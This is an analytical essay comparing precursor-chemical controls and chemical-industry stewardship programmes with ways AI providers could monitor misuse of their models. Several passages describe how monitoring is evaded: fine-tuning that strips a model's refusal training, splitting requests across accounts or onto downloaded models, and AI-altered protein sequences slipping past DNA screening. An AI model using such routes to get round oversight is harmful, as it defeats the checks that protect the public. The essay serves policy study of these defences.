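The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking lists precursor chemicals in two tables and asks governments to monitor trade in them. Manufacturers and traders are supposed to tell their governments about suspicious orders. For chemicals in the more tightly controlled table, an importing country can ask exporting countries to notify it before a shipment leaves, so that it can check whether the buyer is real. The International Narcotics Control Board oversees the system. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a Czech study, the Board considers controlling the point where legal and illegal business meet to be one of the most valuable ways to reduce supply.

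The convention binds governments, so it depends on national laws to reach the companies. The United States passed its law in the same year. American sellers of listed chemicals have to report orders of extraordinary size, unusual methods of payment, and other signs that a customer means to make drugs. (Wholesalers of opioid medicines have a comparable duty to detect suspicious orders from pharmacies.)

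Methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, should be a good target for such controls. Most of its ingredients have many substitutes, but its makers generally need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are common in cold medicines. These two chemicals come from large and complex industrial plants, so there are few original sources.

Congress nevertheless had to legislate repeatedly, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). The 1988 law covered the two ingredients as bulk powder but not in finished products such as tablets. Congress extended the controls to ephedrine tablets in 1993. In 1996 it tightened the rules on larger sales of products containing the ingredients but exempted blister packs, and it kept this exemption when it lowered the threshold to 9 grams in 2000. Each time, producers moved to whatever form remained unregulated,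 and by the early 2000s many were using ordinary cold medicine from shops.

### The 1995 shortage and the retail limits

In mid-1995 the American government acted against companies supplying the ingredients for methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in *The War on Drugs*. The drug's price tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for treatment by about a third. Drug use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. These are very large effects for a policy that did not target dealers or users. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

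The market also recovered quickly. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly did within eighteen.

The study compares the same market before and after the action, so something else could have caused the change, though this seems unlikely because the change was so large and sudden. The comparison gives weaker evidence about how long the effects would have lasted if the rest of the drug market had not changed.

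The next big attempt targeted shoppers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine containing the two ingredients a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most required customers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. A federal law then set similar rules nationwide.

Early figures may overstate the effect of state precursor laws, because drug laboratories were already becoming rarer across the country before most states had acted. In 2005, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that police in Oklahoma had seized 51 percent fewer laboratories in the year after the state's law took effect. In Oregon, seizures fell about 42 percent over four months.

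Dobkin and colleagues got around this by comparing changes in states that had just introduced limits with changes over the same months in states that had not. They estimated that the laws cut the number of laboratories discovered by 36 percent but production capacity by only about a quarter, because the biggest laboratories were less affected.

The number of laboratories may have fallen a little more than the number discovered. The police find only some laboratories, and they may have found a larger share once a few departments began visiting people whose names kept appearing in shop logbooks. If the number of laboratories fell by half while the chance of finding each one rose by a tenth, discoveries would fall by only 45 percent.

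Drug users, however, seem hardly to have noticed:

| | Action against suppliers, 1995 | Limits on shoppers, 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | No clear change |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | No fall, perhaps a small rise |
| Signs of use | Hospital admissions halved | No clear change in positive drug tests at work or in hospital |
| Arrests | Felony methamphetamine arrests halved | No clear change in drug arrests |

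The likely explanation is imports. By the DEA's estimates, smaller domestic laboratories supplied only about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and imports from Mexico were rising around the time the states acted. The laws still did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which catch fire and leave toxic waste. But a policymaker who counted only laboratories would have thought the laws were reducing drug use.

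Even lab incidents began to rise again in the United States in 2007, as producers changed their methods and sent groups of people from shop to shop, each buying a legal amount of the ingredients. Electronic systems for tracking purchases had little effect on this practice, which police call "smurfing". Stoecker (2015) links the rebound in American laboratories to Mexico's restrictions on its own imports of the ingredients in 2008 and 2009.

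Over the longer run, the price of a gram of pure methamphetamine fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56 to 92 percent, according to DEA figures reported in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Mexico had become the main supplier. Nobody knows what the price would have been without controls, but the controls did not keep methamphetamine scarce.

### Substitutes and slow lists

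Every system for monitoring precursors needs a list of chemicals, and criminals can use a published list to learn which ones to avoid. Drug producers in Europe now use what the European Commission calls "designer precursors", which have no known legitimate use except in research and innovation. Chemists can develop these faster than officials can add them to the list.

The EU is trying to speed up its controls. In 2026 it added nine drug precursors to its list, with controls applying from September. Eight of them are used to make four synthetic stimulants, according to the EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency. The Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's two laws on drug precursors with one. Legislators were still working on the proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) appeared in June 2026. The European Parliament's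 *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* explains that the proposal should also reduce the burden on lawful traders, who bear the cost of every addition to the list.

Lists of chemical weapons are updated even more slowly. In an opinion piece, *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) points out that 27 months passed between the first use of the nerve agent Novichok and its addition to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. He worries that AI will help people find unlisted substitutes and wants regulators to list chemicals by their effects as well as their structure. He thinks the companies selling chemical design software won't notice the misuse because their customers keep their work secret to protect intellectual property.

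Over more than two decades, police have uncovered over a dozen plots involving ricin, a plant toxin whose source is easy to get, but there are no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to make nerve agents. Jogalekar credits the existing controls on ingredients for this difference. There could be other reasons, such as the danger to the person making them, but the pattern is at least what we would expect if the controls worked. It is also an example of substitution, since some of the would-be poisoners chose a different poison.

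### When watching the ingredients works

Dobkin and Nicosia thought the 1995 action succeeded because so few companies supplied the ingredients, and they doubted it would work as well against cocaine or heroin. Inspectors can monitor a short list of substances from a few sources, but their job becomes much harder once drug producers can switch to thousands of shops or to suppliers in another country.

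It also helps that a laboratory uses up its chemicals with every batch and has to buy more, since each purchase gives sellers another chance to notice it. If the supply stops, production stops too, even if the producer knows exactly what to do.

Sellers also need some idea of what a normal order looks like. A farm supplier knows roughly how much fertiliser a farm of a given size needs in spring, so it can spot an order for ten times as much, or one from somebody with no land.

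Finally, somebody has to combine the sellers' records, because ten shops may each sell one packet to the same person without any of them having reason to worry. Smurfing took advantage of this gap. The EU's system is rather weak here because sellers report only the orders they find suspicious and keep the rest in their own files, so a careful buyer who uses several shops might never be reported. Each member state also has its own contact point, which makes a buyer who crosses borders harder to follow.

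### Looking for AI's precursor

Williams and colleagues suggest basing AI rules on the explosives rules. Providers might have to vet or license customers who want to modify a model significantly, and report suspicious activity. A supplier can monitor several things, some of which resemble a precursor chemical such as sulphuric acid much more closely than others.

A provider could list a few dangerous subjects, such as certain laboratory methods, and watch for requests about them. The credentials Wybitul describes would then work a little like a licence to buy stronger acid.

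Unlike chemicals, instructions don't get used up. Someone who gets a good set never has to come back for more, so the provider may have only one chance to notice. The number of questions is also a weak sign of danger, since a student revising for an exam may ask two hundred questions about viruses in an evening, while a dangerous person might need only three. The provider can learn what is normal for a particular customer, but not for a new account with no history.

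Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Fewer people do this than chat with a model, and those who do it through an API have to send the provider their training data. Fine-tuning therefore resembles an order for precursor chemicals more than chatting does. It is also worth monitoring because a customer can use it to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

It is hard to decide which fine-tuning orders to monitor. Williams and colleagues considered thresholds based on the amount of data or computing power and found that both would miss a customer who removes a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. Customers could also stay just below the threshold, much as smurfs buy precursor chemicals just under the legal limit. A rule based on the type of data would have to separate weapons-related biology from ordinary biology, which may not be possible. Anyone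 who has downloaded an open-weight model can also fine-tune it without ordering anything from its developer.

**Large computing orders** have a physical side that the other inputs lack. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can rent out that much computing power, and they meter its use. A cloud company can therefore notice a giant order without reading the customer's data, just as an explosives seller can notice an unusually large purchase.

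Williams and colleagues suggest that, if downstream developers need regulating, the amount of computing power they use could be one of the triggers. The threshold might start very high, for example at a tenth of the amount that brings an original developer under the rules. This would probably be a fairly good way to find out who is making powerful new models. It would do little about the misuse of existing models, because answering a request for help with fraud takes about as much computing power as answering one for help with a wedding speech.

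**Synthetic DNA.** Someone who wants to misuse biology needs materials as well as knowledge, so companies that supply the materials may be able to watch for misuse that an AI developer cannot see. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA. The customer submits a sequence online, and the company makes the molecule and ships it.

Careful gene synthesis companies compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches one of these, an expert reviews the order and may ask what the customer wants it for. A university virology laboratory can usually give a good answer, but an unknown customer ordering from a home address might not. Several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen orders, and the US government issued guidance the following year.

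Synthetic DNA is the best match for a chemical precursor. It is a physical product, and the company making it sees exactly what sequence the customer wants and can refuse the order before shipping anything. But each company sees only the orders placed with it, and some may screen badly or not at all. Customers who have machines that make DNA in their own laboratories don't need to place an order. Substitutes can also evade the lists of harmful sequences used for screening. In 2025 Microsoft scientists and their collaborators reported that AI design tools could alter the sequences of harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers then improved it, and it caught most, but not all, of the altered sequences.

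An AI provider doesn't know what happens in a user's laboratory. The company selling the user DNA knows a little about it, but hasn't seen the user's conversation with the model. A worrying conversation and a slightly odd order might each be weak evidence of misuse, but much stronger evidence when combined. At present, each company would have to judge from its own evidence. An authority that received suspicious-transaction reports from both could connect them. Using precursor monitoring this way would be better than asking either company to guess what the other knows.

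### Copies and harmless pieces

Many dangerous projects have no later step like the DNA order, where a supplier could check the buyer. A fraudster or hacker may need only text and an internet connection. Mistakes can also do more harm because a model's answers are easy to copy. A chemical seller who wrongly approves a sale loses one drum, while a model's answer can be on a public forum an hour later. Stopping precursor supply in 1995 made methamphetamine scarce for a few months, but closing an account doesn't remove the answers its owner has already saved.

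Sellers who watch for odd orders can also miss a project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests, a problem Jogalekar discusses as the "mosaic theory". The EU's explosives rules address a simple version of this problem by requiring sellers to consider unusual combinations of products. A provider with an API could do better than a shop because it receives every question from an account. But it has no list of innocent-looking questions to watch for, comparable to the shop's list of eighteen substances.

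The user can also spread the questions over several accounts or companies, or put the most revealing ones to a downloaded model. Then no provider sees enough to be suspicious, just as no pharmacist did. Pooling reports would help only if somebody had noticed enough to report. Pooled reporting does work for one narrow class of material. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it, although they don't have to look for it. Such material is usually recognisable from a single image, whereas a plan for an attack that has been split into many innocuous questions usually can't be recognised from any one of them.

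Precursor controls were also designed to catch customers who lie, but most of the harms the AI Act was written to prevent come from customers who don't. A recruiter may tell the provider that it will use a model to rank applicants, order a normal amount and pay by bank transfer. The provider would have nothing suspicious to report, even though the ranking may be unfair.

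## Voluntary stewardship programmes: industry promises about use after sale

A stewardship programme is an industry's voluntary promise to look after its products once they are sold. It is meant to cover honest customers as well as criminals, since a workshop can poison its staff with a solvent it bought honestly. The best-known programme is the chemical industry's Responsible Care, and economists have spent about two decades testing whether it works.

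### An industry with one reputation

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that other chemical companies' share prices fell too. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) recounts that the proportion of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Careful companies therefore suffered for another company's carelessness and could do little about it alone.

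In 1989 the American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes prescribed activities but did not set the results each company had to achieve. A member had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to cut. King and Lenox point out that a member could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Every year each company graded its own progress on a form signed by its chief executive.

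The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it relied on help and embarrassment instead. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". From 1996 the association gave a committee of its board the names of members making slow progress, and in 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association said it had never expelled anyone.

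### What members promise about their customers

The product stewardship code is the part of *Responsible Care* that matters most for AI. Suppose a chemical company's sales representative sees a customer's staff cleaning kitchen equipment with an industrial degreaser. Under the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's original American code, the company must encourage its employees to report "identified misuses" and must use the reports in judging the product's risks. It must then work with the customer to improve matters. If it sees no improvement, it should take further measures, which can include ending sales.

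An AI provider could make almost the same promise. However, the code requires a company to correct a customer only once it has identified a bad practice, and it requires periodic reviews of distributors but not of customers. It also deals mainly with direct buyers, whom the company should encourage to pass safety information down the supply chain.

The Canadian codes go further. Under the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2025), members must actively seek feedback about end uses and consider possible misuse in their security planning. They must also take reasonable care to prevent customers and resellers from selling on their products, or products made from them, "for illegitimate purposes". The current American version, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Product Safety Code*, is vaguer. It requires companies to understand their value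 chain (the businesses that handle a product before and after them) and to take corrective action "when appropriate".

A Canadian member that had never asked what its buyers did with a product could not use this as an excuse, because it had promised to ask. Under a similar rule, an AI provider could not excuse its ignorance of how customers used its models if it had never asked them.

### Whether members behaved better

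The main evaluations cover members' own factories. King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level they expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large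 reduction that the programme had not caused.

Any such comparison has to account for members choosing to join. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems join to get help, members may look worse than outsiders even if the help is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, here facts that make a company more likely to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant in question. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The New Jersey pressure would not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana.

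A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

There are two reasons to doubt the exact figure. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner equipment from one plant to another. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample, also found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and only some of its calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 percent. But neither version found that the programme made members' plants cleaner on average.

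The same two economists got results much more favourable to the programme when they studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

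A plausible reason a programme would prevent accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, stewardship is less likely to work for AI, because the harm from a customer's misuse also falls mostly on people other than the developer.

None of these studies measured what customers did with the chemicals, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. Still, emissions ought to be easier to control than misuse, because a company can measure its own emissions and change the process that produces them, and the government publishes the figures. If a voluntary promise fails under those conditions, it would need some special advantage to prevent misuse by a customer three steps down the supply chain.

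### Free riders and bad company

Lenox explains three ways such a programme can go wrong. A company that stays outside benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Companies with the most to hide gain the most from membership, so they have a particular reason to join (adverse selection). Once they have joined, they have less reason to make an effort, because membership already protects them (moral hazard).

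A company that performs poorly can even use its membership in court as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The association has few ways to punish members, because competition law limits fines and boycotts organised by competitors, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave and stop paying fees.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that Responsible Care lacked inspections and penalties, and that adding them would change the result. Their good example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute's members knew that a regulator with real powers backed it.

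In 2002 the chemical industry announced compulsory audits by independent firms. The audits began in 2005, and every member company had to complete one by the end of 2007. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, companies must renew their certificates every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but they don't require its emissions to be below any particular level.

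In the published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants over the same years. They found no statistically significant average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. This result doesn't contradict the earlier accident study, since the programme may have prevented accidents before the audits began.

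King has nevertheless said, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of certification make this hard to accept for emissions and accidents. The industry's own figures, in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), show a 6 percent reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without non-members for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that the programme achieved.

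### Disciplining a distributor

The evidence on companies' dealings with each other is more encouraging. Nash describes interviews that researchers conducted at 16 mid-sized chemical firms in 1995. The firms varied widely in what they did inside their own plants, and some had done little more than write down their existing practices. But all 16 demanded more of their distributors than before and had begun to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals. A handful had stopped using distributors that fell short.

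Distributors then faced a different audit from each supplier. Partly to end this, their trade association set up its own programme, with compulsory checks by an outside firm. The association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later expelled nine more for refusing site inspections.

Nash suggests that companies find it easier to police their trading partners than each other. A manufacturer can switch distributors, while a trade association that expels a member loses income. These audits covered safe storage and transport, not what the final customer did, and Nash had no data on whether they reduced harm. They are still the nearest thing to evidence that stewardship can change behaviour after a product leaves the factory.

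For AI, this suggests focusing on companies that resell access to models. A provider can require a reseller to check its customers, audit those checks, and stop supplying a reseller that refuses. The provider would lose revenue by cutting off a reseller, which may explain why chemical companies found it easier to drop a distributor they paid than it would have been to drop a paying customer.

### The promises AI companies make

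Most large AI providers publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists things customers must not do with a model, such as committing fraud or developing weapons. Customers agree to the policy when they sign up, so it binds them. Many providers check their API traffic for violations, but the policy usually leaves them free to decide whether to look and what to do about any violations they find.

Developers of open-weight models put similar restrictions into licences. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on recipients. Meta attached an acceptable-use policy to its Llama 2 model in 2023 and asked people to report violations.

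In this way a restriction can, at least on paper, follow a model however many times it is passed on, but information about the model's use doesn't return to the developer in the same way. A company that downloads BLOOM doesn't have to tell BigScience what it is building, and BigScience doesn't have to ask, whereas a Canadian chemical company would have to ask its customers.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models and to publish a framework explaining how they would do it. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Their assessments are supposed to consider foreseeable uses and misuses of a model.

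The Seoul signatories thus accepted a duty of foresight, which is more than the industry associations would accept in the dispute over the EU's AI Act. They did not promise to find out what any particular customer was doing. The commitments concern severe risks, so a recruiter's unfair ranking of job applicants would mostly fall outside them, and no body can punish a signatory that breaks them.

Companies signed the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the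 end of January 2027.

An outside auditor is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, though outside audits did not measurably reduce chemical companies' emissions. Having a safety team and an auditor does not by itself oblige a provider to learn anything about downstream use. The standards will determine whether the accord creates that obligation in practice. The auditor will have something useful to inspect if the standards require a provider to keep records of how it investigates misuse, but will add very little if the audit only confirms that the safety team exists.

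### What the companies disclose about use

If providers were practising full stewardship, they should be able to report something about how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from training data to effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

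| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies disclose little about how people use their leading models after release or how those models affect the economy. The only other subjects on which they disclose so little are training data and computing power. They disclose more about their tests of a model's abilities and risks, though often not in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

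Part of the fall in scores probably comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators, added new ones on usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

The index also measures only what companies make public, so a provider with a low score may know a great deal about its customers without disclosing it. Companies do seem to withhold some information by choice. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies released new information on about 17 indicators each, and several explained for the first time how they enforced their usage policies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a high score is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

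Membership of a voluntary body makes no obvious difference to a company's score. The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of advanced models, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though it helps companies meet legal duties under the AI Act. Companies that had signed it scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as usage policies. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

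### Turning a promise into a duty

Voluntary codes can still influence the law. American law covered 13 percent of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado cite in their draft. Legislators may have had other reasons for acting, but the industry had already worked out how to do much of what they later required. Something similar has begun in AI. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the ones promised in Seoul.

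Courts can also borrow from these codes. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what others in its trade do. If most AI providers asked their business customers about end uses, a provider that never asked would find it harder to argue that its ignorance was reasonable. A low common standard might protect careless providers, but courts don't have to accept it. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

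Williams and colleagues want governments to give upstream and downstream developers voluntary guidance on the risks of modified models, but they expect that binding rules for upstream developers will also be necessary.

To bind a provider, a stewardship promise would have to be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "we ask every reseller twice a year what its customers use the model for" rather than "we take misuse seriously". Someone outside the industry would also need access to the records and the power to impose a penalty that the provider can't escape by leaving the programme. King and Lenox called for "informed outsiders" of this kind, and they noted that their own study was possible only because American factories had to report their emissions. No government publishes a comparable record of misuse for each AI provider, so researchers would lack the data to repeat the study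 on AI companies.

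## How providers monitor API usage and what they find

Providers can log each request that reaches a model through an API, analyze it with software, or have someone read it. Most large providers do some of each, and a few publish accounts of the misuse they caught.

### A design from 2020

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) set out the basic idea of monitoring AI services for misuse before most people had heard of chatbots. It examined services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google then rented out, such as software that finds faces in photographs. The research group included Cobbe and Singh, who later wrote about accountability horizons, and had some funding from Microsoft.

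They began with the bills. All three companies charged by use, so they already kept a record of how many requests each customer sent and of what kind. Javadi and colleagues proposed adding to this record and searching it for signs of misuse. For a face-recognition service, the provider could draw on several kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Time of the request, the customer's internet address, size of the image |
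| Request | The image itself |
| Response | The faces that the software found |
| By-products | The string of numbers that the software computes for each face |
| Derived data | A profile of how this customer normally uses the service |

The provider would then check the data against "misuse indicators". A very high rate of face requests, or many different faces over time, might mean that the customer was watching a whole population. Repeated searches for one face might mean that it was tracking a particular person. If the customer's images kept showing placards as well as faces, it might be identifying protesters. Amazon and Microsoft already had crude limits of this sort. Amazon's software would not detect more than 100 faces in one image, though Javadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether concern about surveillance was the reason.

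Indicators can cover only the misuses that someone has anticipated, so the design also compares each customer's usage with its own past usage and with that of other customers. This works only if most customers behave properly. Javadi and colleagues acknowledged that it can suggest misuse but not prove it. For example, a customer that suddenly sends images of a million faces may be running surveillance for a police state or sorting wedding photographs.

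They also noticed that EU law gave providers a reason not to monitor their customers. It protected companies that hosted unlawful material for others as long as they didn't actually know about it. A provider that monitored its customers might learn of such material and then have to act on it, so it might prefer to "play dumb".

Monitoring by counting usage suits face recognition unusually well, because mass surveillance requires a lot of faces, which a provider can count. A provider learns much less from counting requests to a language model, so language model providers rely more on content.

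### From a request to a ban

A customer might say it is building a shopping assistant and then send many questions about breaking into hospital networks. The provider's metadata might show a jump in traffic or a connection from a new country, but it would not show that the questions were about hospitals. The provider may also store the text itself, within the limits of its contracts and privacy law.

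Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as violence or fraud. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the classifiers that monitor OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud check both what the customer sends and what the model answers, and give any harmful content a severity level. Checking the answer is useful because a vague question can draw a very specific reply. Some providers also run classifiers that can stop an answer before the user receives it.

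A single alarm is usually weak evidence of misuse, so Microsoft's software also scores each customer's behaviour over time. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with signs that the customer is acting deliberately, such as repeated jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). Forty questions about hospital networks mixed with jailbreaks would raise the score far more than one such question alone. A provider can also compare accounts. Five new accounts that share a payment card and send nearly identical prompts probably belong to one person.

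Microsoft then takes a sample of the suspicious text and, by default, has another AI model review it. An employee reviews the text if the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. The employee needs a manager's approval, must use a secured computer, and must be in Europe if the customer's service runs there. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, although Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

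A provider can truthfully tell its customers that its staff hardly ever read their traffic, even if its programs examine much of it. When a provider tells a regulator that it does not see what customers do, the regulator has reason to ask whether that means only its staff or also its programs.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends access. This is much like the American exporter's duty to ask about a red flag, except that Microsoft imposed it on itself. Both Microsoft and the shopping company may learn from the exchange that one of the company's users sent the hospital questions, or that a thief is using the company's account.

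Serious cases may go to investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team works out what the user was doing and, if it can, who the user is. It then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve the company's defences. Its leads come from intelligence partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools and enforcement staff. Providers must also decide whether to tell anyone else, as OpenAI had to after it banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

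### Studying use in bulk

Providers use these methods to find customers who misuse their models. They can also study what customers in general are doing, which bears more directly on the claim that providers cannot know what their models are used for.

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for monitoring usage. A model summarises each conversation, for example as "asks for help debugging a website". The software groups similar conversations, and a model gives each group a title and description, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest under broader headings. An analyst can then browse the headings without reading any conversations.

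Anthropic analyzed a million conversations and found that building websites and apps was the most common use. It also found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though each request looked harmless on its own.

Clio was also a useful check on the classifiers. They had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs, because a CV contains personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how to kill monsters. They had also missed some harmful material when the user asked for a translation.

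In September 2025 Anthropic published a similar analysis of business customers' API traffic. Anthropic classed 77 percent of that use as automation, meaning that customers delegated a task to the model instead of working through it with the model. A company that can measure this can also find out whether its customers use its model to rank job applicants. It might not learn which recruiter was doing so or whether the ranking was fair, but it would know that it was supplying a hiring tool, which is more than the industry argued in 2022 that a provider could know.

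This method is poor at finding lone offenders, such as one person planning an attack, because Clio discards small groups to protect privacy.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful conversations are rare, so they are hard to find even with a very good classifier. Here is an example with invented numbers.

A provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A second, independent review catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones.

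| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The classifier flags about 10,095 conversations. If the provider banned every flagged user, it would ban about 105 innocent people for each guilty one. The second review reduces the flagged conversations to about 186, which a small team could read in a week. However, more than half of those are still harmless, and about 14 harmful conversations have gone undetected.

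In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* its rate of false alarms, then the share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, this is close to *ps*/*f*. Halving the false alarms would therefore nearly double the share that is real, but raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent would hardly change it.

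The invented false-alarm rate may be generous. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks in their tests from 86 to 4.4 percent, but also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 10 million ordinary conversations would produce about 38,000 false alarms.

The result also depends on the second review being independent of the first. If the second reviewer is a model much like the first, both may wrongly flag the same poisoning scene in a detective novel. If the second review wrongly confirmed 10 percent of the harmless conversations instead of 1 percent, only 8 percent of the conversations flagged by both reviews would involve real misuse.

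The same arithmetic explains why providers look for patterns. An innocent user with 20 conversations has about a 2 percent chance of setting off this classifier at least once, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting it off at least twice. Somebody who has three harmful conversations has a more than 99 percent chance of setting it off at least twice. These figures again assume that errors are independent, whereas the detective novelist will be wrongly flagged every day. Even so, a provider that considers an account's history can do much better than one that judges each conversation separately.

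### What the threat reports contain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of the misuse a provider has caught. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, fraud, and work on biological and conventional weapons.

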